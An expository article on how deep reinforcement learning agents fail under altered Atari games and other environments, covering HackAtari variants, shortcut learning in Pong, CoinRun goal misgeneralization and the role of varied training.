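In Atari Breakout, a small loss of skill can cause a large loss of points. Suppose an agent misses the ball with probability $p$ each time it comes down, and every successful return is worth the same. The average number of returns before a miss is

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If an agent's miss rate rises from 5% to 14%, it makes about 6 returns per ball instead of 19, and its score would fall by two thirds. Rainbow-IQN lost that much with the narrow paddle, even though it still returned the ball 86% of the time. To lose 92% of its score, as it did with the invisible wall, it would have to miss about 39% of the time, so it would still make three returns in every five attempts. Real play is more complicated because the ball speeds up and higher bricks are worth more, but an agent that keeps less than a tenth of its score may have kept most of its ability to return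 the ball.

So we can't tell from a low score on a variant how much of the policy has failed, or which part. The agent may have lost track of the ball, moved the paddle too late or returned every ball to a place with no bricks. A specialist's score helps separate the variant's difficulty from the failure to transfer, but only if the specialist has learned the variant well, which it hadn't in the timed games.

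A high score can be just as misleading. Rainbow-IQN scored higher in Breakthru than on the standard game without any training on the new rule, but this doesn't show whether it adjusted its aim. *Toybox* reports the same problem in Space Invaders, where its version of the game was so easy that even random actions scored fairly well. It removed two of the three shields to see whether the agent would spend more time behind the remaining one, and recorded the agent's position as well as its score. The agent kept to the same parts of the screen whichever shield remained.

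## Simplified Atari games tested on agents and people

When a narrower paddle lowers an agent's score, part of the drop comes from the game being harder. Testing agents on easier versions of games can remove that part. A team at the Technical University of Darmstadt did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, testing agents on 32 variants of 17 Atari games and people on 15 of those variants. The team reasoned that if people who have learned a game do at least as well on a variant, an agent that has learned the same skills should too. A drop in its score would then reveal "flawed reasoning rather than increased task difficulty".

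### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the team changes the games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold values such as the positions, colors and speeds of objects. To find out what each byte does, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (*OCAtari*, 2023) had people and agents play while software tracked the objects on the screen. They then looked for bytes whose values rose and fell with an object's position, and also changed bytes one at a time to see how the picture changed.

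In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used this knowledge to build game variants. In Freeway, the road-crossing game, setting bytes 77 to 86 to zero turns every car black, and setting bytes 33 to 43 to the same number makes the cars travel side by side. Some edits are harder to find. Pong stores the position of the computer's paddle in both byte 21 and byte 50, but only overwriting byte 21 moves the paddle, because the game restores byte 50 at the next step.

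The first release of HackAtari had 50 variants of 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224. The changes range from drastic ones, such as removing every enemy, to ones a player might miss, such as moving the shields in Space Invaders one or three pixels to the right.

### What happened to the scores

All six pixel-based agents are model-free. DQN and three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN) learn the value of each action, while PPO and IMPALA learn a policy and a value estimate together, as A3C does. Each agent trained on the unaltered game for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play. As in the tests of the cartridge variants, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time.

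The team measures performance change by dividing an agent's advantage over random play on the variant by its advantage on the original game, then subtracting one. A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random play on the variant.

The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variant for two of the agents and for people. The agents' scores are averages of the middle half of their game scores, which limits the effect of a few very good or very bad games.

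| Variant | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player looks like a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist, police cars replace two banks | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling, top two pins only | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
| Boxing, player in red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
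| Breakout, paddle and ball in red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes stand still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
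| River Raid, firing only when necessary | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders, shields three pixels right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| StarGunner, no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 variants. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, and its average over all the variants stayed above the level of expert human players. The Darmstadt team reports that IMPALA still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

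IMPALA's raw score more than halved on nine of the ten games counted as losses. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where its score rose from 45 to 62 but the listed score for random play rose from 63 to 90. The 63 is probably a copying error, since it and its confidence interval match one of PPO's Bowling scores, and the same table quotes an earlier figure of 23 for random play. Bowling would still count as a loss with 23 as the random score.

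It's hard to say what made IMPALA sturdier, because it has both a larger network than DQN and a different training method. PPO might have helped to separate the two effects, but its network is described as DQN's in the main text and as similar to IMPALA's in the appendix.

### Red paddles and shifted shields

The variants of Breakout and Space Invaders are useful because they leave the player's task almost unchanged. These are the scores for all six agents (C51 wasn't available for Space Invaders):

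| Agent | Breakout | Bricks red | Paddle and ball red | Space Invaders | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 | – | – | – |
| MDQN | 284 | 261 | 15 | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

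Recoloring the paddle and ball hurt every agent badly. Most of these agents receive grayscale images, so the new color changes only the brightness of their input. PPO fell to 4 points, while the pixel-based PPO agent that Blüml and colleagues tested on a similar change still scored 52. The loss therefore varies even between agents that use the same algorithm. Red bricks did much less harm, except to C51 and i-DQN.

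The Space Invaders results are stranger. After a one-pixel shift, DQN lost 70% of its advantage over random play and PPO lost none, even though shrinking the screen to 84 pixels across reduces the shift to about half a pixel. With a three-pixel shift, PPO kept 81% of its advantage and DQN kept 9%. PPO's result is close to the 83% that A3C kept when Vicarious raised the bunkers in its own version of the game. Lack of variation in training can't by itself explain why the agents differed, as was also the case with the recolored bricks that Beylier and colleagues tested.

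HackAtari can also make the Breakout ball drift sideways or pull it up or down, but the 2025 tests used only the color changes. None of HackAtari's listed variants raises the paddle or adds a wall.

### Agents that receive objects

The team also tested agents that receive information about objects, either as masked images or as a list of the objects and their positions. As we would expect, color changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. All of them scored zero in the version of Kangaroo without dangers.

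SCoBots were the steadiest agents. They choose actions with a decision tree based on relations between objects, such as the distance between them. Their scores fell by about 20% overall and by less than 30% on nine of the 15 variants. Part of this steadiness is less impressive because some of the original scores were low. In Breakout, for example, SCoBots averaged 21 points both before and after the paddle and ball turned red.

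In Freeway, though, SCoBots improved from 30 points to 41 when the cars stopped, more than the people managed. Object information alone evidently wasn't enough, because another agent that received a list of objects but used an ordinary network to choose its actions fell from 31 to zero.

### How people took the test

The team recruited players aged 18 to 73 online and paid each £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 for good scores. Each person played only one game. They practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played the variant for 15 minutes.

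According to the appendix of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 160 people completed the study. The team excluded those who had stopped playing or reported technical trouble, which left 128. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another. Both counts work out to only about nine people per game, so the averages are imprecise. For Frostbite with still ice, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

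Everyone played the variant last, and nobody took a second 15-minute test on the original, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The two-point gain in Breakout may come entirely from practice, since a red ball is no easier to hit. Practice is a less likely explanation for the gains in Freeway, where scores doubled, and Frostbite, where they rose fivefold.

People could also learn during the 15 minutes they spent on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed, so only the agents took a strictly zero-shot test. People were given written instructions as well. A sample page for Freeway explains the aim of the game and adds, "All cars are stopped," whereas an agent has to work out from the screen that anything has changed.

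The measure rewards steady scores rather than high ones, and most of the people were weak players. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its advantage but still scored seven times as much as they did. The results show that people adapted better than the agents, but not that they always played the variants better.

Human scores also fell in two games. In Bank Heist the loss was slight, and the game may have become harder, since the added police cars constantly chase the player. In Ms. Pac-Man people lost about a third of their score in the new maze. The team suggests that the players were tired or had learned safe routes that didn't fit the new layout. If the second explanation is right, people can overfit to a maze too, though the agents lost far more.

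### The opponent's paddle in Pong

One of the 15 variants came from a discovery about what agents use to play Pong. The agent moves the right paddle up and down, and the computer controls the left one. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and an agent's score is its points minus the computer's. An agent that plays randomly loses by nearly 21 points.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) introduced SCoBots in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found the problem by reading one agent's decision tree. The agent chose its moves by checking the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and it largely ignored the ball.

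An agent can follow the computer's paddle instead of the ball because the paddle tracks the ball up and down with a slight delay. In normal play, the correlation between their heights is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to follow.

The researchers then checked whether ordinary pixel-based agents had learned the same trick. When they hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play, the scores of PPO and DQN agents fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had suggested that these agents were tracking the ball, because the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

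In a second version, the opponent stops after returning the ball and starts moving again once the agent has hit it. The ball stays visible and returning it requires the same movement as before, but the agent can no longer use the opponent's movement as a cue while the ball approaches. In the 2025 tests, five of the six pixel-based agents fell from winning scores between 5 and 20 to scores between −13 and −18. IMPALA dropped only from 9 to 6.

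Delfosse and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects that a SCoBot receives and training it that way. This agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent, so the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to play well. Their 2024 tests of HackAtari showed that, for pixel-based agents, the version with the stopping opponent is just as learnable as the original. PPO averaged −12.6 on that version after training on ordinary Pong, but 18.1 after training on the version itself.

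A drop in score alone shows only that something about a change mattered. In Pong, the researchers first identified a cue the agents used and why it worked in training. When they then broke the link between the cue and the ball, the agents failed as predicted. An agent trained without the cue did not need it.

The case is strongest for the SCoBot because we can read its rules. For the pixel-based agents, removing the paddle creates an unfamiliar image, which can ruin an agent's play even if the paddle was never a useful cue. Stopping the opponent is a better test because the paddle still looks normal, although the agent has rarely seen these combinations of paddle and ball heights. A more direct test would hold the opponent's paddle at various heights as the ball approaches and measure whether the agent moves toward the height of the paddle or of the ball.

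The Pong result fits the training-variation explanation well. The opponent and the ball almost never separated in training, so an agent could follow the opponent instead of the ball without scoring worse. The result fits the pixel-pattern explanation less well, because the SCoBot didn't have to find objects in pixels. It received the correct objects as input and still learned to rely on the opponent. However, IMPALA's small loss in performance suggests that training on ordinary Pong doesn't force every agent to depend on the opponent.

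### Does failing an easier game show the wrong reasons?

The argument from simplification assumes that the original game teaches everything the variant requires. This assumption can fail, as it does in Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching the monkeys that attack her on the way earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. When the monkeys are removed, the climb becomes safe and people do much better, but an agent that has learned to punch loses its source of points.

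Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on the danger-free version for 10 million frames, and it still scored zero. Removing the danger doesn't make the game easier for an agent that has to discover the rescue for itself. The agents in the original game were pursuing the reward they received, which didn't match the game's story. People knew the story because the instructions told them what the player was supposed to do.

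Freeway supports the team's argument better. The cars are stopped in places that leave the way clear, so the chicken only has to keep walking. DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN all scored about zero, which difficulty can't explain. But the agents may still have been following a sensible rule. If they had learned to wait while a car was close, they would wait forever beside a stopped car. In the original game a nearby car is dangerous, whereas the opponent's paddle in Pong doesn't affect the ball's path once the ball is on its way.

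The team also concludes that deep agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning", but its evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The color of the Breakout ball, like the game's black background, never changed in training, so it couldn't serve as a shortcut. Failing when the ball is red is a real weakness, but it is different from following the wrong paddle.

The comparison with people also doesn't show why agents have this weakness. People had played each game for only about half an hour before the variant, compared with the agents' 926 hours, but they brought years of other experience. That experience could explain the gap just as well as thinking in terms of objects could, as in Vicarious's comparison of A3C with a first-time player. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make the prior experience of agents and people more similar, for instance by training agents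 on many other games first, or by redrawing a game so that knowing about balls and walls doesn't help people.

### The 2026 follow-up

In October 2026, the same research group returned to the question in *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026). They rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets researchers change the rules in the code instead of searching for the right byte of memory. They trained PPO on 15 of the games, including Breakout, for 10 million steps each and then tested it on modified versions without further training. Scores fell on most of the modified versions, and in several games a simplification or a redrawn character was enough to make the agent fail. This extends the 2025 result to new software and new modifications, but it isn't an independent replication.

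Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy "in ways that make comparisons ambiguous". They recommend reporting changes to the appearance, the rules and the rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder versions. Under that scheme, Breakout with a red ball, where an agent must handle a familiar task with a new look, would no longer count toward the same average as Kangaroo without monkeys, where it must find a new way to score.

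## What varied training does and does not repair

Many of the changes that ruin an Atari agent's play affect features that stayed the same throughout training, such as the ball's color or the paddle's height. An obvious remedy is to vary those features during training. The two explanations of the failure differ most on how well this would work. Researchers have tested it at length, though mostly in other games.

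### Why reward can't choose between the policies

Take a ball at position $(x,y)$, with $y$ counted downward from the top of the screen, that falls at speed $v_y$ and drifts sideways at speed $v_x$. If the paddle is in row $h$, the ball reaches that row at

$$x^{*}=x+\frac{v_x\,(h-y)}{v_y}$$

One policy reads $h$ from the screen and moves the paddle to $x^{*}$. Call it the own-row policy. The fixed-row policy instead uses a constant $H$, the row the paddle always occupied in training. There are endless mixtures of the two, which use the row

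$$h'=H+w\,(h-H)$$

for some number $w$. Setting $w$ to 0 gives the fixed-row policy, and setting it to 1 gives the own-row policy.

In training, $h$ always equals $H$, so $w$ multiplies zero. Policies with $w=0$, $w=1$ and $w=-3$ choose the same action in every state and earn exactly the same reward. Changing $w$ changes no action, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero and $w$ keeps whatever value it started with. If the paddle then moves up by $k$ pixels, the policy's aim is off by

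$$\frac{(1-w)\,k\,v_x}{v_y}$$

If the paddle is raised four pixels and the ball falls at 45 degrees, the fixed-row policy misplaces the paddle by four pixels and would probably still return the ball, but the policy with $w=-3$ misplaces it by 16 pixels and misses. So when training doesn't determine $w$, the resulting policy can do worse than one that ignores the paddle's height.

A real network has no single weight like $w$, but its connections from screen rows where the paddle never appeared play a similar role. What those connections do depends on something other than reward, such as their starting values or the network's design. A penalty on large weights, like the one Farebrother and colleagues added to DQN, would also determine $w$, but it would push $w$ toward 0, which gives the wrong policy here.

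Reward can choose between the policies once the height varies. Suppose the paddle sits higher in a share $\alpha$ of training episodes. The average scores $J$ of the two policies then differ by

$$J_{\text{own}}-J_{\text{fixed}}=\alpha\,\big(V_{\text{own}}-V_{\text{fixed}}\big)$$

where each $V$ is the policy's average score with the raised paddle. To take invented figures, suppose both policies return 95% of balls at the usual height, but with the raised paddle the own-row policy still returns 95% and the fixed-row policy only 60%. That is an average of 19 returns before a miss against 1.5. If a tenth of the episodes have the raised paddle, the own-row policy gains 1.75 returns per ball, or about 10%. If one episode in a hundred does, it gains less than 1%, which could easily get lost in the noise of training. Some variation is therefore necessary, but a very small amount may not be enough.

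### When limited training hides part of the game

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem as one of hidden information. Their example is a robot looking for the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map perfectly in its training zoos, so training favors the map. In a new zoo, the map still shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

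Nothing is hidden in the new zoo itself. The robot just hasn't seen enough maps to know what this one means, so for the robot the otters' location is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this with a probability distribution over all the environments $M$ that are consistent with the training data $D$. The best policy for new situations is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid D\big]$$

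the average score of policy $\pi$ over those environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximizes the score in the training environments alone.

The difference matters most when an agent can try again. In one experiment, a DQN agent had to keep guessing what an image showed until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. On new images, it often repeated the same wrong guess forever. Versions of the agent that guessed at random after a first mistake, or eliminated wrong answers, did just as well in training and better on new images. Suppose, for example, that one label has an 80% chance of being right and another has 20%. An agent that eliminates wrong answers makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent with no memory makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average at best, by choosing the more likely label two thirds of the time and the other one third. An agent that always picks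 the more likely label never finishes a fifth of its episodes.

An agent trained only on standard Breakout has seen nothing that shows whether the fixed-row rule works at every height. Staying under the ball does work at any height, but an agent that did this in the *Toybox* test sometimes bounced the ball straight up and down and made no progress, so training on the standard game may favor riskier methods. An agent could also learn from its first miss that something had changed. But if a network receives only four frames, the miss soon drops out of its input, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network with a longer memory for using it to detect such changes.

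Ghosh and colleagues used their analysis to develop LEEP, a method that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. With the same 200 training levels, LEEP did better on new levels than PPO in three of four games and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not. The training method therefore matters as well as the number of levels. But resampling the training levels would help little in standard Breakout, because every sample would contain the same layout.

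### What robustness implies about causal knowledge

Vicarious argued that A3C hadn't learned cause and effect. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a *causal model* of it. A causal model records which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, and can predict what would happen if someone set a variable by hand.

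The measure of success is *regret*, the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. An observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal model exactly if the agent has zero regret under every change. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent has two options, and the environment undergoes change $A$ with probability $q$ and change $B$ otherwise. If the better option differs between the two changes, the agent switches at some probability $q^{*}$, where the options are equally good:

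$$q^{*}D_A+(1-q^{*})D_B=0$$

$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the amounts by which the first option beats the second under each change. The switching point therefore gives the ratio of $D_A$ to $D_B$. The observer can work out the whole model by finding many such points for different mixtures of changes.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with every mixture of *local interventions*, which change a variable without regard to the others. Moving an object by a fixed distance is an example.
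- The best decision must depend on the environment, so that no single policy is always right.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that cope without being told.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. A program that labels images meets this condition.

Even then, the theorem allows for rare exceptions in which the probabilities happen to cancel out.

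Breakout doesn't meet the last condition, because the agent moves the paddle, which redirects the ball. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved an extension to agents whose actions change their environment and showed how to apply it to sequences of decisions.

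An agent that isn't robust may still have a causal model, because the theorem shows only that robust agents must have one. Richens and Everitt also proved a partial converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out a good policy after any change the theorem covers. An agent that fails might therefore lack part of the model, have the model but not use it to choose actions, or not have noticed the change. Kansky and colleagues took A3C's low scores with a raised paddle to establish the first explanation, but the scores are consistent with all three.

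Robustness to one kind of change doesn't require a full causal model. A policy that stays under the ball would cope with any paddle height but couldn't aim the ball around a wall. So if varied training made an agent robust to paddle height alone, a critic could still say that it doesn't understand the game. If training made an agent robust to nearly every change, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that the agent would have to possess the causal knowledge that critics find missing, even if nobody had designed it to. But they also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and a feature that never varies is a clear case of missing data.

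### How many levels it takes

The most detailed early measurements come from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so their number is not limited. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, always for 256 million steps. They then tested the agents on new levels with no further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for DQN's network and the deeper network used in IMPALA.

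| Training levels | DQN's network, training levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, training levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

CoinRun agents trained on a few hundred levels solved nearly all of those levels but far fewer new ones, much as the pixel-pattern explanation predicts. Much of what they had learned applied only to particular levels. With thousands of training levels, the gap almost disappeared. Both sides of the dispute over varied training are therefore partly right about CoinRun, since a network can store separate solutions to a small number of levels but learns something that carries over to new levels when it trains on many more.

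The network also made a large difference in CoinRun. After training on 4,000 levels, IMPALA's network solved 96% of new levels and DQN's solved 78%, with the same kind of algorithm and training levels. The Darmstadt tests left open whether IMPALA's unusual robustness came from its network or its training method, and the CoinRun result is some evidence that the network contributed. DQN's three-layer network, which many Atari agents use, may therefore be a poor guide to what model-free learning can achieve with varied training.

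Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewarding it for acting less predictably, also improved its performance on new levels more than any of the regularization methods the researchers tried. Other games needed more training levels. Agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

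*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Agents overfit small sets of levels in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they trained on. In many games, training on more levels also improved performance on the training levels, probably because agents learned skills on the easier levels that helped with the harder ones.

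The same paper describes an experiment designed to resemble Atari training. The agent always played the same levels in the same order, moving to the next only when it had finished the last, and it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but its performance collapsed when the levels came in random order. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that it had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". The same network and algorithm generalized well when trained on many levels, which supports the training-variation explanation. Atari Breakout may be a more extreme case, because the layout is the same in every episode and even a cleared wall comes back unchanged.

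### Levels from another designer

In these experiments, the same program made the training and test levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) added a harder test in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. They trained A2C agents on four games and tested them on both program-made and human-made levels. The table gives average scores in a version of the dungeon game Zelda after 60 million training steps. The game has five human-made levels, numbered 0 to 4, and none of these agents had trained on level 4.

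| Training levels | New generated levels, hardest setting | Level 4, made by people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Level 0 only | 0.51 | −0.58 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 2.37 | 1.91 |
| Generated, hardest setting | 3.56 | −0.62 |
| Generated, difficulty rising with success | 4.28 | 0.96 |
| Maximum possible | 6.87 | 8.00 |

The agent trained on level 0 averaged 6.97 there but did no better than random play on level 4. Training on generated levels helped most on other generated levels. But an agent trained on just four human-made levels did better on level 4 than agents trained on a huge variety of generated ones. Level 4 is only one level, so the exact ranking may not mean much, but more variety evidently isn't always better if it is the wrong kind.

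The result was starker in Frogs, a road-crossing game, where an agent whose training levels grew harder as it improved won 57% of new generated levels at the hardest setting but none of the five that people had made. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems, an agent trained on hard generated levels earned about 63% of the maximum on new generated levels and between 45% and 76% on those made by people. Justesen and colleagues describe the failures as overfitting to the level generator instead of to a single layout, and conclude that success depends heavily on the generator's design.

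An agent can train on an enormous number of layouts and still fail when a new designer arranges the same objects differently, which complicates the training-variation explanation. Justesen and colleagues estimated that their generators could make at least 100 million layouts for each game. The pixel-pattern explanation could account for the failure if the agent has learned a broader set of patterns. Solarfox is harder to explain that way, because the skill carried over to another designer's levels with little loss.

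### The coin that never moved

CoinRun levels vary in almost everything except the position of the coin, which is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level.

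Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in all 100,000 levels, just as the fixed-row and own-row policies do in standard Breakout. The variety of layouts taught the agents to run and jump in new levels, but did not teach them which of the two to do when the coin was elsewhere. An agent that solves 98% of new levels in the earlier CoinRun tests may therefore be running right and ignoring the coin, because those levels also have the coin at the end.

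Langosco and colleagues distinguish *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, in which it stops doing anything useful. Most of the Breakout failures look more like capability failures. The agent with a rectangle on its background scored almost nothing, so it wasn't skillfully pursuing some other goal. But both kinds of failure can come from a feature that never varied during training.

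Measuring the failure takes some care, because an agent that runs right will touch many coins by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could come entirely from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and moving it in more levels made this rarer still. The network and the algorithm stayed the same. This failure therefore depended on whether training varied the coin's position, not just on how many levels there were.

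*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level and then coped with coins anywhere in the test levels. This looks like generalization beyond the training range, which Marcus argued neural networks do badly, but it may not carry over to Breakout. The picture in the original CoinRun is centered on the player, so a coin in the middle of a level can look much like one near the end. The view in Breakout doesn't move, so a paddle above its training range always appears in pixels where the agent never saw it during training.

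Results were less encouraging in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. Agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

If reward doesn't determine which policy an agent learns, other influences must, and Langosco and colleagues found several signs of this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color rather than shape, though both had always led to reward. In CoinRun, one agent's value estimate and policy favored different things, and neither favored the coin. The value estimate was highest at the wall that ends each level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it.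 When the researchers let the character pass through that wall, the policy kept moving it right in all 114 trials.

*CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by continuing to train on levels where the coin had moved, without reward information from those levels. So more reward information isn't always needed to resolve the ambiguity, but the agent still had to see levels where the coin was away from the end.

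### How rare the variation can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the right variation an agent needs. They built three maze games in which a mistaken goal usually leads to the same behavior as the real one. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner nearly always works. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and collecting every key makes sense as long as there are fewer keys than chests.

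The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the first and third games, but only about 1% in the second. These results, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, suggest that no single threshold applies to every game.

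Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that training may not correct a mistaken goal if the levels that separate it from the intended goal are rare. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, suppose training stops at any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share $\alpha$ of levels that separate the goals is no larger than $\varepsilon$, a policy that always pursues the mistaken goal can qualify, because it loses at most one point on each of those levels and at most $\alpha$ on average. The same arithmetic applies to the rare raised paddle. The theorem shows that the mistake is possible but not that a particular network will make it.

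These agents received a grid that marked what each square of the maze contained, so they didn't have to find cheese or keys in an image. They still learned the wrong goal when too few training levels contradicted it. This failure is hard to attribute to trouble with pixels, which supports the training-variation explanation.

Training on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, instead of on random levels, can reduce the amount of variation needed. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it keeps getting those levels until it learns to look for the cheese. In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels separated the goals, while random selection failed. The strongest method, which also made small edits to levels and knew the best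 possible score for each, did well at every share above zero that the researchers tested.

The practical versions are less reliable because they have to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own play. In the game with keys and chests, where good scores on the important levels are hard to reach by luck, one of these methods did worse than random selection. Selection also can't help if no training level separates the goals, and editing levels then helps only if the edits can create one that does. In Breakout, a system like this would soon reveal that an agent plays badly with a raised paddle, but only if its possible edits included raising the paddle.

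### The missing experiment on Breakout

The most direct way to settle the dispute over Vicarious's result would be to train a model-free agent on Breakout with many paddle heights or wall positions, then test it on new ones. No one appears to have published this experiment. In the 2017 comparison, only Half Negative Bricks varied A3C's training layouts, and it changed the positions of the bricks but not the height of the paddle.

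*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) is the closest recent work. Their software, Pharos, can generate versions of a game with different settings, and they list scores for DQN and PPO on Breakout with various screen sizes and paddle widths. They were studying what makes a game hard to learn, so these scores don't show whether an agent trained on several versions could play another. Their main finding was that the same underlying game could be much easier or harder for an agent depending on whether it received images or a short list of numbers describing the state. A test of varied training on Breakout should therefore include both kinds of input, because otherwise a failure might be due to the difficulty of the images.

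Researchers have had the tools for the missing experiment for years. Vicarious released its variants as code, and researchers can use *Toybox* to change the game both during and after training, although its own tests changed the game only after training.

Judging from results in other games, an agent would probably need far fewer versions of Breakout than the thousands of levels that CoinRun required, because paddle height is a single number with at most a few dozen useful values. The same simple policy, staying under the ball, also works at every height. A model-free agent that often practiced at different heights would very likely be able to learn to play at a new height between them. Performance at heights outside that range is harder to predict, because a standard network would again have untrained connections for those rows of the screen.

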